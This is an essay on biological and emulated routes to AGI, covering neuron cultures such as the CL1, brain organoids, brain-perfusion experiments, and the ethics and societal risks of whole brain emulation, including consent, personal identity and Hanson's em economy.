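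The most thorough evidence of learning comes from Zhou and colleagues, at Cortical Labs and the Honda Research Institute. They had 26 cultures of human neurons search for food on a simulated six-by-six grid. At every step, the culture received a signal indicating whether the smell of food was strongest ahead, to the left, or to the right or behind, and its activity determined whether it moved forward, turned left or turned right. The researchers tried 1,296 ways of encoding the signal over some 4,000 hours and found 12 that consistently produced learning. They kept the software fixed during each trial. Chips without cells showed no such learning, and neither did the cultures' activity when the researchers shuffled which region controlled which action. These results are hard to explain unless the neurons changed in some useful way.

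Zhou and colleagues also report that their best cultures outscored a deep Q-network, a standard program that learns by trial and error, by a factor of 1.18 in one test and 1.25 in another. This does not show that neurons are better than software at the task. The cultures and the program each had only 150 steps in which to learn, a severe handicap for a deep Q-network, which normally gets many thousands and can take them in seconds. The task also has only three possible signals and three actions, so a rule such as "turn towards the smell" would do well with no training. The researchers left out simple methods like this because they wanted to compare the cultures with a system that learns in complex ways.

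Schottlender and colleagues, at Dresden University of Technology, found that performance fell quickly when the task got harder. They shrank images of handwritten digits to 16 pixels, sent them to a single CL1 culture and used feedback to encourage correct answers. Their best setting distinguished 0 from 1 with 95.6% accuracy, up from 91.9% without feedback. With other encoding methods, accuracy was lower with feedback than without it. With four symbols instead of two, accuracy was 50.6%. Guessing would give 25%, so the culture's activity still carried information, but ordinary software separates all ten digits almost perfectly.

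### The first products

The CL1 is already on sale for $35,000, according to TechSpot's *This $35,000 computer made of living human neurons can run Doom* (2026). Cortical Labs claims on its website that its neurons need "minimal energy and training data to master complex tasks". Kagan, who works for the company, is more modest about their skill at the shooting game Doom. The Czech news site Lidovky.cz quotes him in *Human brain cells in a test tube have learned the famous video game Doom* as saying that the cells play like a beginner who has never seen a computer.

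*Brain cells for rent*, an article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, reported in late 2026 that the CL1 had about 40 customers, some of whom used it remotely. It also described a University of Nebraska team that used reservoir computing to train a CL1 to play the racing game Mario Kart in a few minutes. In unpublished tests, the CL1 could still play after the team had trained it on other tasks. This does not by itself show that the neurons have the lasting memory that the Santa Cruz organoids lacked, because in reservoir computing the trained part is normally the software, which can be saved.

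Companies are now linking these machines together. *"A genuine shift"*, by the Russian channel RTVI, describes a rack of 20 CL1 units in Singapore, where technicians feed the cells every three days. Accounts differ on whether each unit contains 200,000 or 800,000 neurons. Edwards (2026) reports in *Makers of world's first biological computer combine 15 living computers* that Cortical Labs has connected 15 units into a system called HIVE, in which separate groups of neurons work on different parts of a problem. She says early experiments suggest HIVE could outperform conventional AI at certain tasks, but the claim is poorly supported without published results and a description of the AI used for comparison.

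### Larger pieces of tissue need blood

The organoids that Smirnova and colleagues describe have fewer than 100,000 cells and are less than half a millimetre across, about a three-millionth the size of a human brain. Growing them larger is hard because most organoids have no blood vessels. Nutrients can soak only about 0.3 millimetres into the tissue, and deeper cells starve. Some laboratories have grown organoids 3 to 5 millimetres across and kept them for more than a year. Smirnova's team wants to reach 10 million cells, and expects to need networks of tiny channels to carry oxygen and nutrients in and waste out.

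A host animal can supply a brain organoid with blood. In 2022 Sergiu Pașca's group at Stanford University reported grafting human brain organoids into the brains of newborn rats. The rats' blood vessels grew into the grafts, which matured further than organoids do in a dish and came to fill about a third of one side of the cortex. Some of the human neurons responded when the researchers moved the rats' whiskers. The researchers also trained rats to lick for water when light activated the grafted cells, which showed that the human tissue could influence behaviour.

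A whole brain already has the size and organisation that organoids lack, and surgeons have long tried to keep one alive outside the body it came from. In 1970 the American neurosurgeon Robert White attached the head of one rhesus monkey to the body of another. Monkeys given this operation woke up, followed movement with their eyes and tried to bite. White could not reconnect the spinal cord, so they were paralysed from the neck down, and they survived for days at most. The operation showed that a primate's brain can keep working on another animal's blood supply.

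The Italian neurosurgeon Sergio Canavero later announced that in 2017 he would perform the operation on a person. His first volunteer, Valery Spiridonov, a Russian man with a muscle-wasting disease, withdrew. In November 2017 Canavero said that the surgeon Xiaoping Ren and his team in China had rehearsed the operation on two corpses. No operation on a living person has followed. Even a successful one would have given an existing person a different body without creating a new intelligence.

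BrainEx, which Vrselja and colleagues at Yale University published in 2019, came closer to putting a brain into a machine. They connected the brains of slaughtered pigs to a pump four hours after death. *Evaluating the translational value of postmortem brain reperfusion technology* compares the equipment to a heart-lung machine combined with a dialysis machine. The equipment pushed fluid through each brain's arteries in pulses, as a heart would, for six hours. The fluid contained drugs to protect cells and haemoglobin to carry oxygen, but no blood cells.

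Circulation returned to the small blood vessels, and fewer cells died than in untreated brains. *Precautionary Principle and Post-Mortem Brain Resuscitation* lists other functions that recovered, including blood vessel responses, cells' use of energy, and synaptic activity in a few neurons that the team tested separately. The team detected no coordinated electrical activity across the brain, which rules out consciousness according to *The Neurology of Death and the Dying Brain*.

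Vrselja and colleagues had tried to ensure this outcome. Their fluid included a drug that suppresses neural firing, they monitored the brains' electrical activity throughout, and they were ready to use anaesthetic and cooling if any organised activity appeared. Because the team suppressed the activity that a thinking machine would need, its absence in the BrainEx experiment does not show whether a brain could have recovered it.

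Later work has tried to preserve the brain's electrical activity. *Liver protects neuron viability and electrocortical activity in post-cardiac arrest brain injury* describes isolated brains kept on a pump at normal body temperature. Including a liver in the circuit helped protect neurons and the electrical activity of the cortex. Shariff, Dobariya and colleagues (2023), in *Maintenance of pig brain function under extracorporeal pulsatile circulatory control (EPCC)*, kept pig brains functioning while a machine controlled their circulation. The life support needed to transplant a brain into a machine therefore seems achievable for short periods.

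But keeping a whole human brain working in a machine would be a strange way to obtain AGI. If the brain came from an adult, the general intelligence would be that person's, and the machine would be keeping them alive. A brain grown from stem cells would be a new mind, but nobody knows how to grow one, and it would presumably need senses, some kind of body and years of upbringing.

### Why connecting a person to a computer is different

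Brain-computer interfaces leave the brain where it is. By 2026, people with paralysis had used them to move cursors, control robotic arms and speak. In one of the best results, published in 2024, surgeons at the University of California, Davis, implanted 256 electrodes in the brain of a man who was losing his speech to motor neurone disease. Software with a 125,000-word vocabulary turned his attempts to speak into text at about 32 words a minute, with about 97% of the words correct. Other devices send signals into the brain, so that someone using a robotic hand can feel when it touches an object.

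These devices restore abilities lost to illness or injury. The general intelligence involved is the user's own and existed before the operation. Connecting the user to a capable AI system would speed up communication between them but would not create general intelligence. If the AI system were generally intelligent, it would have been so without the user.

A good enough link between a person and an AI system might turn the two into a single new mind. The two halves of a human brain, which are joined by about 200 million axons, provide a rough guide to how much communication this might take. The implant made by Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-interface company, has 1,024 electrodes. The number of connections may not matter most, but anyone who claimed to have created a new intelligence this way would have to show that the pair could do things the same person could not do with the same AI system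 and a keyboard.

### What would count as progress towards AGI

The table compares the living tissue now in use with a human brain and with leading AI models.

| | Culture on a CL1 | Brain organoid | Human brain | Leading AI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 200,000 to 800,000 neurons | Tens of thousands to a few million cells | About 86 billion neurons | No cells |
| Lifespan | Up to six months | Over a year in some laboratories | Decades | As long as someone keeps a copy |
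| Supply of oxygen and nutrients | Fluid that staff or a pump must replace | Mostly soaks in from outside | Blood vessels | None needed |
| Tasks | Telling two digits apart, finding food on a small grid, playing Doom badly | Helping software identify Braille letters and voices, briefly balancing a pole | The full human range | Conversation, programming and much other office work |

Even if each CL1 has 800,000 neurons, HIVE has only 12 million, about a seven-thousandth of the number in a human brain. But the lack of organisation is a bigger problem than the number of cells. A honeybee has about a million neurons, roughly as many as a DishBrain culture, and it can fly, find its way home and learn to tell "same" from "different". It has a body and a brain with specialised parts, wired together by a developmental programme that evolution refined, while a culture is a layer of neurons connected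 more or less at random. Growing more of the same tissue would not obviously supply what is missing. This is one reason to prefer organoids to flat cultures, since organoids develop some of the brain's layers by themselves, though Smirnova and colleagues acknowledge that they still lack the regional organisation and complex circuits that higher brain functions need.

A culture's short life also matters because no one can copy what it has learned. Engineers can train an AI model once and run it on thousands of machines, but they would have to train each culture separately and start again every six months. Living tissue is attractive mainly because engineers can use it without copying a brain, but this also leaves them no way to save what it learns.

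Some of the researchers involved do not claim to be building a rival to AI. David Haussler, who worked on the pole-balancing experiment, told Jacobs the aim was to advance brain research and treat neurological disease, not to replace computers with lab-grown tissue.

To show that living tissue is a route to AGI, researchers would need a culture or organoid that learned several unrelated tasks, retained them for weeks and learned each new one faster than the last. The software around the tissue would have to stay fixed, as it did in Zhou and colleagues' trials, and the tissue would have to beat the simplest program that could do the same job. Performance on tasks chosen in advance would also have to keep rising as the tissue grew. No published experiment comes close to this. The organoids of 10 million cells that Smirnova and colleagues hope to grow would allow a first test of the effect of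 size. If they did no better than organoids a hundredth as large, the case for simply growing more tissue would be much weaker.

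## The objection on behalf of the minds created and the people scanned

A copied brain good enough to count as AGI might also be able to suffer. If it can, the people who run it need the same kind of justification for their actions as doctors and scientists working with patients and laboratory animals. *Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) is the central work on the subject. Sandberg used to run simulations of neural networks, and in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* he recalls switching off his computer one evening and wondering whether he had just killed something. He decided that the network was simpler than the bacteria under his shoes, but that a sufficiently complex network might be worth caring about.

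### Treating the copy like the original

Researchers will probably emulate animals before people, and there is no agreed test for whether software can suffer. Sandberg therefore proposes judging the treatment of an emulated animal as we would judge the same treatment of a real one. Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain* quotes his principle that emulations "should be treated as the corresponding animal system absent countervailing evidence". BioEdge's *Great suffering software!* reports that, when moral status is uncertain, he advises assuming that the copy could have all the mental properties of the original and acting accordingly. A human emulation would then deserve to be treated as a person.

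An emulation reproduces the internal causes of an animal's behaviour. If those causes also make the animal feel pain, the copy feels pain too. Philosophers disagree about whether they do, and Sandberg does not try to settle this. Instead, he compares two possible mistakes. Scientists who are kind to a copy that feels nothing lose some time and some experiments, whereas scientists who treat a feeling copy as a mere program could hurt thousands of emulated animals without noticing. The second mistake looks worse unless the lost experiments are very valuable.

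Sandberg also writes that pinching an emulated mouse's tail involves the same cruel impulse as pinching a real mouse's tail. This argument is weaker because it applies equally to a convincing cartoon mouse that feels nothing.

Sandberg told Ars Technica that the simplest evidence that a copy is not conscious would be electrical activity unlike the real animal's, since the model would then be a poor copy. Activity resembling an epileptic seizure would also suggest that the copy was not conscious, although he found that case more worrying.

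The rule works best for a close copy of a known animal. Fudan University's Digital Brain is a very loose copy of Jianfeng Feng, and nobody thinks it should have his rights. Sandberg's exception covers it because the model leaves out so much of Feng's brain. But the exception does not specify how closely a model must resemble the original to be protected, and many models in the coming decades will be partial copies.

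### An emulated mouse in a pain study

Suppose a laboratory wants to test a new painkiller on an emulated mouse with a damaged nerve. For a living mouse, guidance from the US National Academies calls for adequate pain relief unless there is a scientific justification for the pain. Carbone (2019), in *Ethical and IACUC Considerations Regarding Analgesia and Pain Management in Laboratory Rodents*, describes a long tradition of requiring scientists to prevent, minimise, treat or end animals' pain. This is harder in pain research because, as *Painful dilemmas* explains, ordinary painkillers are usually unsuitable. Scientists can still use gentler procedures and better housing, and they must weigh the remaining harm against the expected benefit. Under Sandberg's principle, the same standards would apply to the emulated mouse.

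The researchers should first ask whether they need a whole mouse. A model of the spinal cord alone might show whether the drug blocks signals there, with no mouse present to feel anything. They need the brain as well if they want to know whether the animal stops guarding its paw.

The team should then count the runs. An experiment on 20 living mice, each in pain for an hour, causes 20 hours of pain. With an emulation, every run can start from the same saved state, which removes the variation between individual animals, so fewer runs might be enough. However, extra runs are so easy that the team might try 10,000 combinations of dose and timing. At an hour each, these would cause 10,000 hours of pain, even if resetting the mouse after each run erases its memory of the pain.

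Sandberg's main remedy is a virtual painkiller, which would leave out the signals that correspond to pain. In a study of memory or blood pressure, this could spare the animal without affecting the result, and the principle would require it. In the painkiller study, it might remove what the drug acts on. The team would then have to keep the pain mild, stop each run as soon as it had its measurement, and abandon the study if it would be too painful for a living mouse. IEET's *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (2015), which introduces a talk by Sandberg, suggests the same limit.

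Virtual painkillers also require knowledge that the copiers might not have, because copying is supposed to work without an understanding of how the brain functions. Ars Technica argues that anyone able to build a digital brain that suffers should know how to bypass its pain centres, but the builders could copy a brain without knowing how it produces pain. Fear and distress would be even harder to remove, since they affect much of what an animal does.

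Advocates reply that emulations would reduce experiments on living animals. If emulated mice suffer as living ones do, replacing each living mouse with an emulated one would only move the suffering into software. Emulation would then reduce suffering only through virtual painkillers, fewer runs, or experiments that stop sooner. Developing emulations also requires killing animals. "We don't want to climb to the heavens on a pile of corpses," Sandberg says in Inverse's *Brain emulations pose three massive moral questions and a scarily practical one*. But laboratories all over the world could use one successful scan, which could eventually spare many animals.

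### Harms that software makes possible

The first human emulations might be badly damaged. *Does whole brain emulation entail…* distinguishes mental disorders already present in the original brain from those that engineers introduce while building the copy. Sandberg argues that switching off an emulation would be wrong if it would be wrong to withdraw life support from a person in the same condition. He foresees many emulated "patients" with no realistic chance of a cure. At the LessWrong memo's price of about $40,000 an hour, running one for a year would cost about $350 million.

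Pausing the patient would be far cheaper. A paused mind feels nothing and does not age, so a pause that ends in a cure resembles a long anaesthetic. If nobody ever restarts the program, the pause amounts to death. Whoever orders a pause therefore needs a credible plan for ending it and money set aside to fund that plan.

Healthy emulations could suffer from their surroundings. A human emulation kept alone in a bare room, for example, would be in solitary confinement. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain* points out that an emulated brain needs an emulated body and somewhere for that body to live, and Sandberg worries that a virtual world might be too dull.

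Speed could make isolation much worse. Ars Technica says emulations could run a million times faster than people, in which case an hour alone would feel like 114 years. The memo's hardware could run them at no more than about five times human speed, so a weekend alone would feel like ten days. An emulation running very slowly would instead see its friends age and die in what felt like a few months.

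Deletion is harder to judge because software can have backups. Sandberg says death is usually bad because it may involve suffering and permanently ends a person's experience and identity. If an emulation is destroyed and restored from last week's backup, it loses a week of memories, which he calls a partial death. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson goes further in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013). He thinks deleting the last copy of an emulated person would be as revolting as killing someone, but that deleting one of several copies is at worst like "property damage". This fits his speculative suggestion that living brains contain quantum information that can't be copied.

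Aaronson's comparison is convincing for an identical copy that has never run. Once a copy has run for a year, it has friendships, plans and memories that no backup contains, and deleting it destroys them. A backup also doesn't undo any pain the copy suffered before it was deleted.

Copying and editing emulations create dangers that people have never faced. Someone who stole an emulation's file could secretly run it, question it, delete it and start again with a different approach until it revealed a password, and the original might never know. Someone able to edit the file could change what the emulation wants, so even its sincere agreement to a task would prove little. An emulation might also have no claim to itself if a company owned the computer and the scan. Sandberg proposes strict privacy protection, along with legally protecting the hardware or letting the emulated person own it, since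 the hardware is in a sense that person's body. He also suggests encrypted simulation and tamper-resistant machines.

### Why emulated minds would be unusually vulnerable

Several philosophers oppose building conscious machines because their makers might cause enormous suffering without realising it. Thomas Metzinger wants a ban on the research, while John Basl would accept safeguards. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, objects that even if makers could keep suffering within limits, emulations, which he calls sims, would still be at the mercy of whoever ran them.

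Chomanski starts with the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis's definition of vulnerability. B is vulnerable to A if B lacks something it needs to flourish, only A can provide it, and A is free to withhold it. Chomanski treats this as a matter of degree. B is less vulnerable if more people can independently supply what it needs, if the need is less important, or if A has less discretion. An emulation would be highly vulnerable by all three measures, since it needs a computer to exist and the operator can switch that computer off. It would have an adult's mind but depend on others as much as a small child does, possibly for its whole life. Unlike adults who choose to depend on friends or airline pilots, it would not have chosen its dependence.

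Supporters of emulation can reply that creating a mind with a life worth living does not wrong it, since it would not otherwise have existed. Chomanski tests this idea with a story about a man named Balthasar. A genie offers to turn a frozen embryo into a child with good prospects, but will also implant a device that lets Balthasar alter the child's personality or kill the child by remote control. Chomanski thinks Balthasar may accept in a world where everyone always acts justly, but must refuse in a world of sadists. In the real world, the answer depends on how well institutions prevent people from abusing such power.

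The first of these verdicts is open to challenge. Philip Pettit and other republican political philosophers hold that living under someone's unchecked power is bad even if that person never uses it, so they think a slave with a kind master is still unfree. On their view, good intentions could not make Balthasar's control acceptable. Chomanski draws on this tradition when he considers democratic oversight, but keeps his verdict on the ideal case.

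He then considers several remedies:

| Remedy | How it would help | Chomanski's main worry |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for makers | Keep out people who are obviously unfit | Interest groups could capture the licensing body |
| Inspection and punishment | Catch and deter abuse | Studies have found little benefit from comparable child protection systems |
| Research ethics committees | Review experiments in advance | Little evidence shows how well they protect human subjects |
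| Hardware rights and encryption | Limit access to the emulation | Imperfect people would have to enforce them |
| Democratic oversight | Let citizens challenge bad rules | Voters might neither know nor care enough |
| Competing protection companies | Give emulations a choice of protector | Animal emulations could not make contracts |
| Choice of citizenship | Make governments compete for emulations' taxes | Animal emulations could not apply |

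Chomanski is most optimistic about competition. Emulations could earn money and spend some of it on protection, and companies would look for mistreated emulations because each would be a potential customer. For animals, he suggests letting outsiders sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages. He recognizes that this would give plaintiffs a financial interest in abuse. Extending existing animal welfare law is an alternative, but the US Animal Welfare Act leaves out farm animals and the rats and mice that laboratories use most.

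His case for competition is weaker than his criticism of the alternatives. He cites evidence that existing institutions protect people poorly, but none that private protection would do better. His plan also relies on customers who can pay, but at the memo's prices an emulation would struggle to cover its electricity and chips. Damaged emulations, which most need protection, would be the least able to buy it. An emulation would also find it difficult to leave a bad protector, because it moves by sending a copy of its file to another machine, and the old host could keep a copy to exploit.

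Several of these remedies could be combined. An emulation could own its hardware, inspectors could check who had access to that hardware, and outsiders could go to court if the inspectors failed. This arrangement would be imperfect, but it would prevent any single body from having complete control.

### Consent to a scan that kills

An MRI scan leaves the person alive, so it mainly raises questions about privacy and the use of the copy. A destructive scan of a living person would kill them. Live Science compares it to assisted suicide with an unknown chance of success.

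Existing practice avoids the problem by waiting. McKenzie, Wowk and colleagues (2024), in *Biostasis*, review ways of preserving people in the hope of reviving them. They say that teams must not start until a health professional has declared legal death, and that any decision affecting the timing of death must be the patient's own. But the brain deteriorates once circulation stops, and some diseases damage it long before then. Thomas Donaldson, a mathematician with a brain tumour, asked the California courts to let the cryonics company Alcor freeze his head before the tumour destroyed his mind. An appeal court rejected his request in 1992.

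A volunteer can understand the procedure and freely choose it, but nobody can tell them whether they will survive. Patients often consent to experimental surgery with poor odds, but afterwards everyone can see whether they lived. A faithful copy would wake up believing that it had survived, even if the original person had died. A successful copy would therefore give later volunteers no evidence about whether they would survive.

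Consent is still possible. A dying person who said "I may be dead, but I want this successor to exist" would understand what they were agreeing to and would lose little time. A healthy person who had been promised immortality would be giving up decades of life based on a disputed philosophical theory. If the law ever allows scanning before death, the dying person's case is far easier to defend.

### Is the copy the same person?

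*Replication Ethics* (2017) separates the question of whether the copy is the same person as the one scanned from the question of whether it is conscious. An emulation could have a full mental life and still be a different person.

The view most favourable to copying is that psychological continuity makes someone the same person over time. On this view, you are the person who started this page because your memories, intentions and character descend from theirs. A good enough copy would have the same link to the person scanned. The philosopher Bernard Williams raised a problem for this view in the 1950s. If a man woke up with all of Guy Fawkes's memories, we might be tempted to say he was Guy Fawkes. But the same could happen to his brother, and two different men cannot both be Guy Fawkes. Emulation would make this problem practical, because an operator could start two copies from the same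 scan.

Others hold that a person is a living body, or at least a living brain. On this view, destroying the brain ends the person, and the copy is a new being with the same memories. McKenzie and colleagues report that many people in their field feel strongly that identity depends on preserving the whole body.

Some advocates try to avoid the dispute by replacing the brain gradually, one neuron at a time. Wiley and Koene (2015) argue in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* that this is no better at preserving identity than scanning the brain and building a copy. If replacing a brain over ten years preserves the person, it is hard to see why replacing it over ten minutes would not, since the end result is the same. A defender of bodily continuity can answer that the body stays alive while it gradually replaces much of its own material, whereas a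 brain cut into slices does not. Wiley and Koene's conclusion could also be a reason to distrust both methods.

*Killed by bad philosophy* cites an operation in which surgeons repair some aneurysms by cooling the brain until all patterned activity between its neurons stops for up to an hour. Patients wake up as themselves, so continuous brain activity cannot be necessary for survival. But they wake with the same brain, so the operation does not show that a copy would preserve the person.

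Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), argued that what matters in survival is psychological connection and continuity, not identity. Suppose surgeons put each half of your brain into a different body, and each half can support your memories and character. Two different people wake up, so you cannot be both, and nothing makes you one rather than the other. It seems to follow that you no longer exist. Yet if only one half had survived, you would have survived with it, and the success of the other transplant does not make the first any less successful. Parfit concluded that you can lose your identity while keeping everything that made survival worth wanting.

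The two people in this story each have half of your brain, but an emulation has none of it, so Parfit also had to claim that the continuity can have any cause. He drew a comparison with artificial eyes, which would be just as good as natural ones if they gave equally good sight. Someone who thinks the physical brain matters for its own sake will reject the comparison. If Parfit is right, being destroyed and replaced by a faithful copy is about as good as ordinary survival, though he thought this also meant that ordinary survival amounts to less than we usually believe.

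Even among cryonicists, who hope to be revived, only about half felt that an emulation would be them in the ways that matter, according to a survey cited in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025). This is one more reason a laboratory should not describe scanning to volunteers as a form of survival.

### Who may decide for the copy

Before the copy runs, only the person scanned can give instructions. Once the copy can speak for itself, it should be able to reject those instructions, whether or not it is the same person. If it is the same person, it can withdraw from research, as any volunteer can. If it is someone new, the person scanned has no more authority to consent for it than parents have to enroll their adult children in experiments.

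This also limits the reply that willing volunteers would remove the objection. Live Science raises the possibility of an emulation agreeing to a painful or lethal experiment on the understanding that a backup will replace it. Current attitudes to self-experimentation rule this out, although Sandberg notes that ideas about acceptable risk have changed before. At a minimum, the emulation that would suffer would have to agree after it had started running, be able to stop the experiment, and be assured that nobody had edited its wishes. If a copy were too damaged to decide, an independent guardian would be a better decision-maker than the laboratory, which would save money by switching the copy off.

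Copying would also create problems for laws that assume each person exists only once. Sandberg asks whether a contract or a marriage binds every copy, whether all copies are guilty of a crime the original committed, and how they should divide the original's property. Voting is especially awkward, because a rich candidate could make a million supporters if each copy had a full vote, but making copies share one vote would reduce each copy's political power because of a decision it might not have made. The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes emulation, accepts in its *Ethics Framework* that questions about identity, moral status and responsibility for an emulation's wellbeing need answers before the technology matures.

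### Donors of tissue

Someone who gives skin or blood cells for a brain organoid faces little of this. The organoid has the donor's genes but none of their memories, and the donor goes on living. Their interests are privacy, money and what people do with the cells. A donor who agreed to "medical research" might not expect a company to sell the resulting neurons inside a $35,000 computer.

The law has often given donors little control over such uses. In 1990 the Supreme Court of California ruled that John Moore, a leukaemia patient, did not own the cells from which his doctors had developed a commercial cell line, but that his doctor should have told him about the financial interest. Requiring the same disclosure would be a sensible minimum for organoid computing. Consent forms could also ask separately about growing brain tissue, training it and selling it, and explain that donors who withdraw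 can stop new cultures but cannot recall those already sold.

A donor's consent would not settle what researchers may do to the tissue if it could suffer. McKeown (2023) points out in *Cerebral Organoid Research Ethics and Pinning the Tail on the Donkey* that to learn how to tell conscious organoids from unconscious ones, researchers might have to create the conscious ones they hoped to avoid. Anaesthesia would not help much, because a culture has to be active to compute.

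Donors of whole brains are in a different position, since the tissue once supported a person. Bexorg, a company that grew out of the BrainEx research, uses machines to sustain donated human brains and tests drugs on them. Brendan Parent, a bioethicist who advises the company, says the brains already have almost none of the coordinated activity that even minimal consciousness would need, and Bexorg gives them the anaesthetic propofol as a further precaution. Making such a brain think would require restoring that activity, and consent to donate a brain for drug testing should not count as consent to that.

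## The objection that it would endanger everyone else

A copied brain could harm people who had no part in making it, whether or not it felt anything. Some critics expect research on copying brains to help people build AI that has no human values. Others fear the power the first emulated people might have, or the effect of cheap copies on wages and politics. Supporters answer that an emulated human would be the safest AGI anyone could build, because it would start out with human motives.

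### Partial knowledge of the brain

Neuromorphic AI uses some of the brain's working principles without copying any particular brain. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that people who try to emulate a brain may get neuromorphic AI first, which he considered the least safe route to AGI. According to The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, emulation efforts would probably spill over into neuromorphic AI, then produce a "distorted human-ish mind", and only later copy a person with beliefs and personality intact.

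The argument needs four premises:

- Researchers will work out the brain piece by piece, so they will be able to reproduce parts of it long before they can reproduce a whole one.
- Some of those parts would make AI more capable.
- AI developers would find out about them and use them.
- The resulting AI would lack whatever makes people care about one another.

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a LessWrong post, defends the first premise at length. Brain regions, cell types and timescales vary widely in how hard they are to measure, so a programme that stalls will probably have solved only some of them. The author thinks solving nearly all the problems would be very good for humanity, but solving between 5% and 95% of them would be quite bad.

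Machine learning could make this worse. Where modellers cannot measure what a neuron does, they can train the model until it performs well, but it is much easier to score how useful a model is than how human it is. The result might behave like a person for 30 seconds, then less and less like one as its inhuman learning rules took effect.

The author also doubts that a careful project could avoid the problem. A project big enough to succeed would have to keep its secrets for many years. A team that can copy a whole brain without understanding it can also copy a small piece of cortex, and so can anyone who learns the method. Leaving out the slow learning rules would keep them away from AI developers, but the model could then form no new concepts or lasting memories. The author thinks such a model, in effect a person who lasts one minute, would be about as useful as a modern language model.

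One commenter on the post objected that AI companies are improving their models quickly anyway. The author replied that emulation is attractive as a rescue only if an emulated human could do something that AI cannot. A successful project would therefore have put that ability into a computer at some earlier point, where others could take it. This argument works better against people who want emulations for their intelligence than against those who want them for their trustworthiness, since a trustworthy emulation could be useful without any ability that AI lacks.

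The second premise is doubtful for wiring maps. Another commenter, who accepts the case against emulation projects in general, thinks the cortex runs a fairly uniform learning algorithm that laboratories can already study in small samples. If so, a map of the whole brain would give AI developers little new information. Innate drives such as loneliness and compassion come from a few thousand other groups of neurons, and researchers characterise about ten of these a year, so studying them all would take centuries at this pace. A map would show which groups to study first, and knowing what makes people kind might help engineers build kind AI. The post's author remains wary, partly because a map of a human brain would include the cortex.

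### How much sooner AGI would arrive

The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates the size of the leak by asking how much sooner AGI would arrive if someone spent $100 million on emulation first. Suppose neuroscience contributes a fraction f of AI progress, the world spends S dollars a year on the relevant neuroscience, and AGI is T years away. Neuroscience as a whole then saves about fT years. The $100 million is a fraction $100 million/(ST) of what the field will spend in that time, so it saves

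fT × $100 million/(ST) = f × ($100 million/S) years.

T cancels out, so the answer does not depend on when AGI arrives. The central value of f is 3%. Annual spending, S, is between $1 billion and $2 billion, so the $100 million is about 7% of a year's spending. Multiplying 3% by 7% gives 0.0021 years, or about 0.8 days, with low and high estimates of 0.2 and 4 days.

The 3% figure is based on neuroscience's modest record of helping AI and on how little the world spends on relevant neuroscience compared with AI. It also assumes that a dollar spent on emulation helps AI as much as the average dollar spent on that neuroscience. Critics can dispute both assumptions. Emulation projects look for the learning rules that earlier neuroscience failed to find, and those rules might not help AI much until most of them are known.

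So the estimate is good evidence that emulation research at its present scale will barely change the date of AGI. It is much weaker evidence about a project that comes close to succeeding, which is the worry raised in the post. If the effect grew in proportion to spending, $10 billion would bring AGI forward by about 11 weeks, but there is no reason to expect it to.

The memo calls an acceleration of a day essentially negligible, but it also estimates that the same $100 million would reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably permanent, by only about three in a million. If an extra year to prepare for AGI would reduce that risk by more than about 0.14 percentage points, losing 0.8 days does more harm than the investment does good. Anyone who thinks AGI is very dangerous would probably value a year more highly than that, so they could accept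 the memo's figures and still conclude that the research does slightly more harm than good.

### A person with too much power

Another fear is that a working emulation could endanger others, because the emulated person might think faster than anyone else, copy themselves and edit their own mind. This objection depends on the assumptions that these advantages would be large, that nobody else could keep them in check, and that the person might misuse them or lose their judgement.

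The post's author agrees that such a person would be extremely powerful and cut off from the rest of humanity, but would probably accept the risk, expecting AGI to wipe out humanity otherwise. Readers who are less pessimistic about AGI have less reason to accept it. One commenter thinks the post understates the danger, because people often treat those weaker than themselves badly, and enhanced emulations would be much more powerful than everyone else.

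Self-editing could also destroy the human motives that were supposed to make an emulation safe. Drugs and small genetic differences already change people's personalities, and making someone far more intelligent would be a much larger intervention. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's notes on a chapter of Bostrom's book, similarly says that we know how people behave but have less idea how modified emulations would.

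Hardware would limit the first emulations to about five times human speed. At a hundred times human speed, by the memo's calculation, the chips would have only a microsecond for each step of the simulation, about as long as a signal takes to cross the network and return. The first emulated people would also depend on a data centre that someone else could switch off. Their power would grow only as computers improved or modellers found simpler ways to run a brain.

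In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) conclude that emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. They also suggest, with less confidence, that it might be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, since there would then be more emulations at the start.

Eckersley and Sandberg also connect the danger to computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if the owners of computers can control who uses them, but it is more likely to destabilise relations between countries if computing time is easy to steal. Secure computers would also make it safer to develop emulation openly. They tentatively favour open research and free software.

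Their argument for achieving emulation early is somewhat weaker now, because the AI industry owns far more computing power than anyone had in 2014. Their advice on openness also conflicts with the net-harm argument. Publishing everything might stop one group from monopolising emulation, but it would also give AI developers every partial result. Openness is the better policy only if a monopoly would be more dangerous than giving AI developers those results.

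### Copied workers

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson forecasts how cheap emulated people, whom he calls "ems", would change society. He did not intend the book as a warning, but he explains in it how copying ems could push wages down to subsistence.

Suppose an hour of an em's work sells for w, and the computer that runs the em costs c an hour. While w is higher than c, anyone able to make another copy can earn the difference. The new copies compete for work, which lowers w until an em earns little more than its hardware costs. Human wages rose above subsistence in the industrial era because economies grew faster than populations, but ems could multiply much faster than humans because a copy of a trained adult needs no childhood. As computers get cheaper, c falls and wages fall with it. Humans who do the same work would have to accept the same pay, which might not cover their food.

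Hanson expects humans to live on investments instead. He thinks the economy might double every month or so, so even small savings would grow quickly. People with no savings would need help from others. He also expects most ems to be copies of fewer than a thousand people. Millions of workers with the same temperament and loyalties could be a formidable political bloc. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* points out that if ems all lived in a few giant cities, as the book predicts they might, a few large bombs could kill them all. It also suggests that their fast minds might deal better than ours with threats such as climate change and nuclear weapons.

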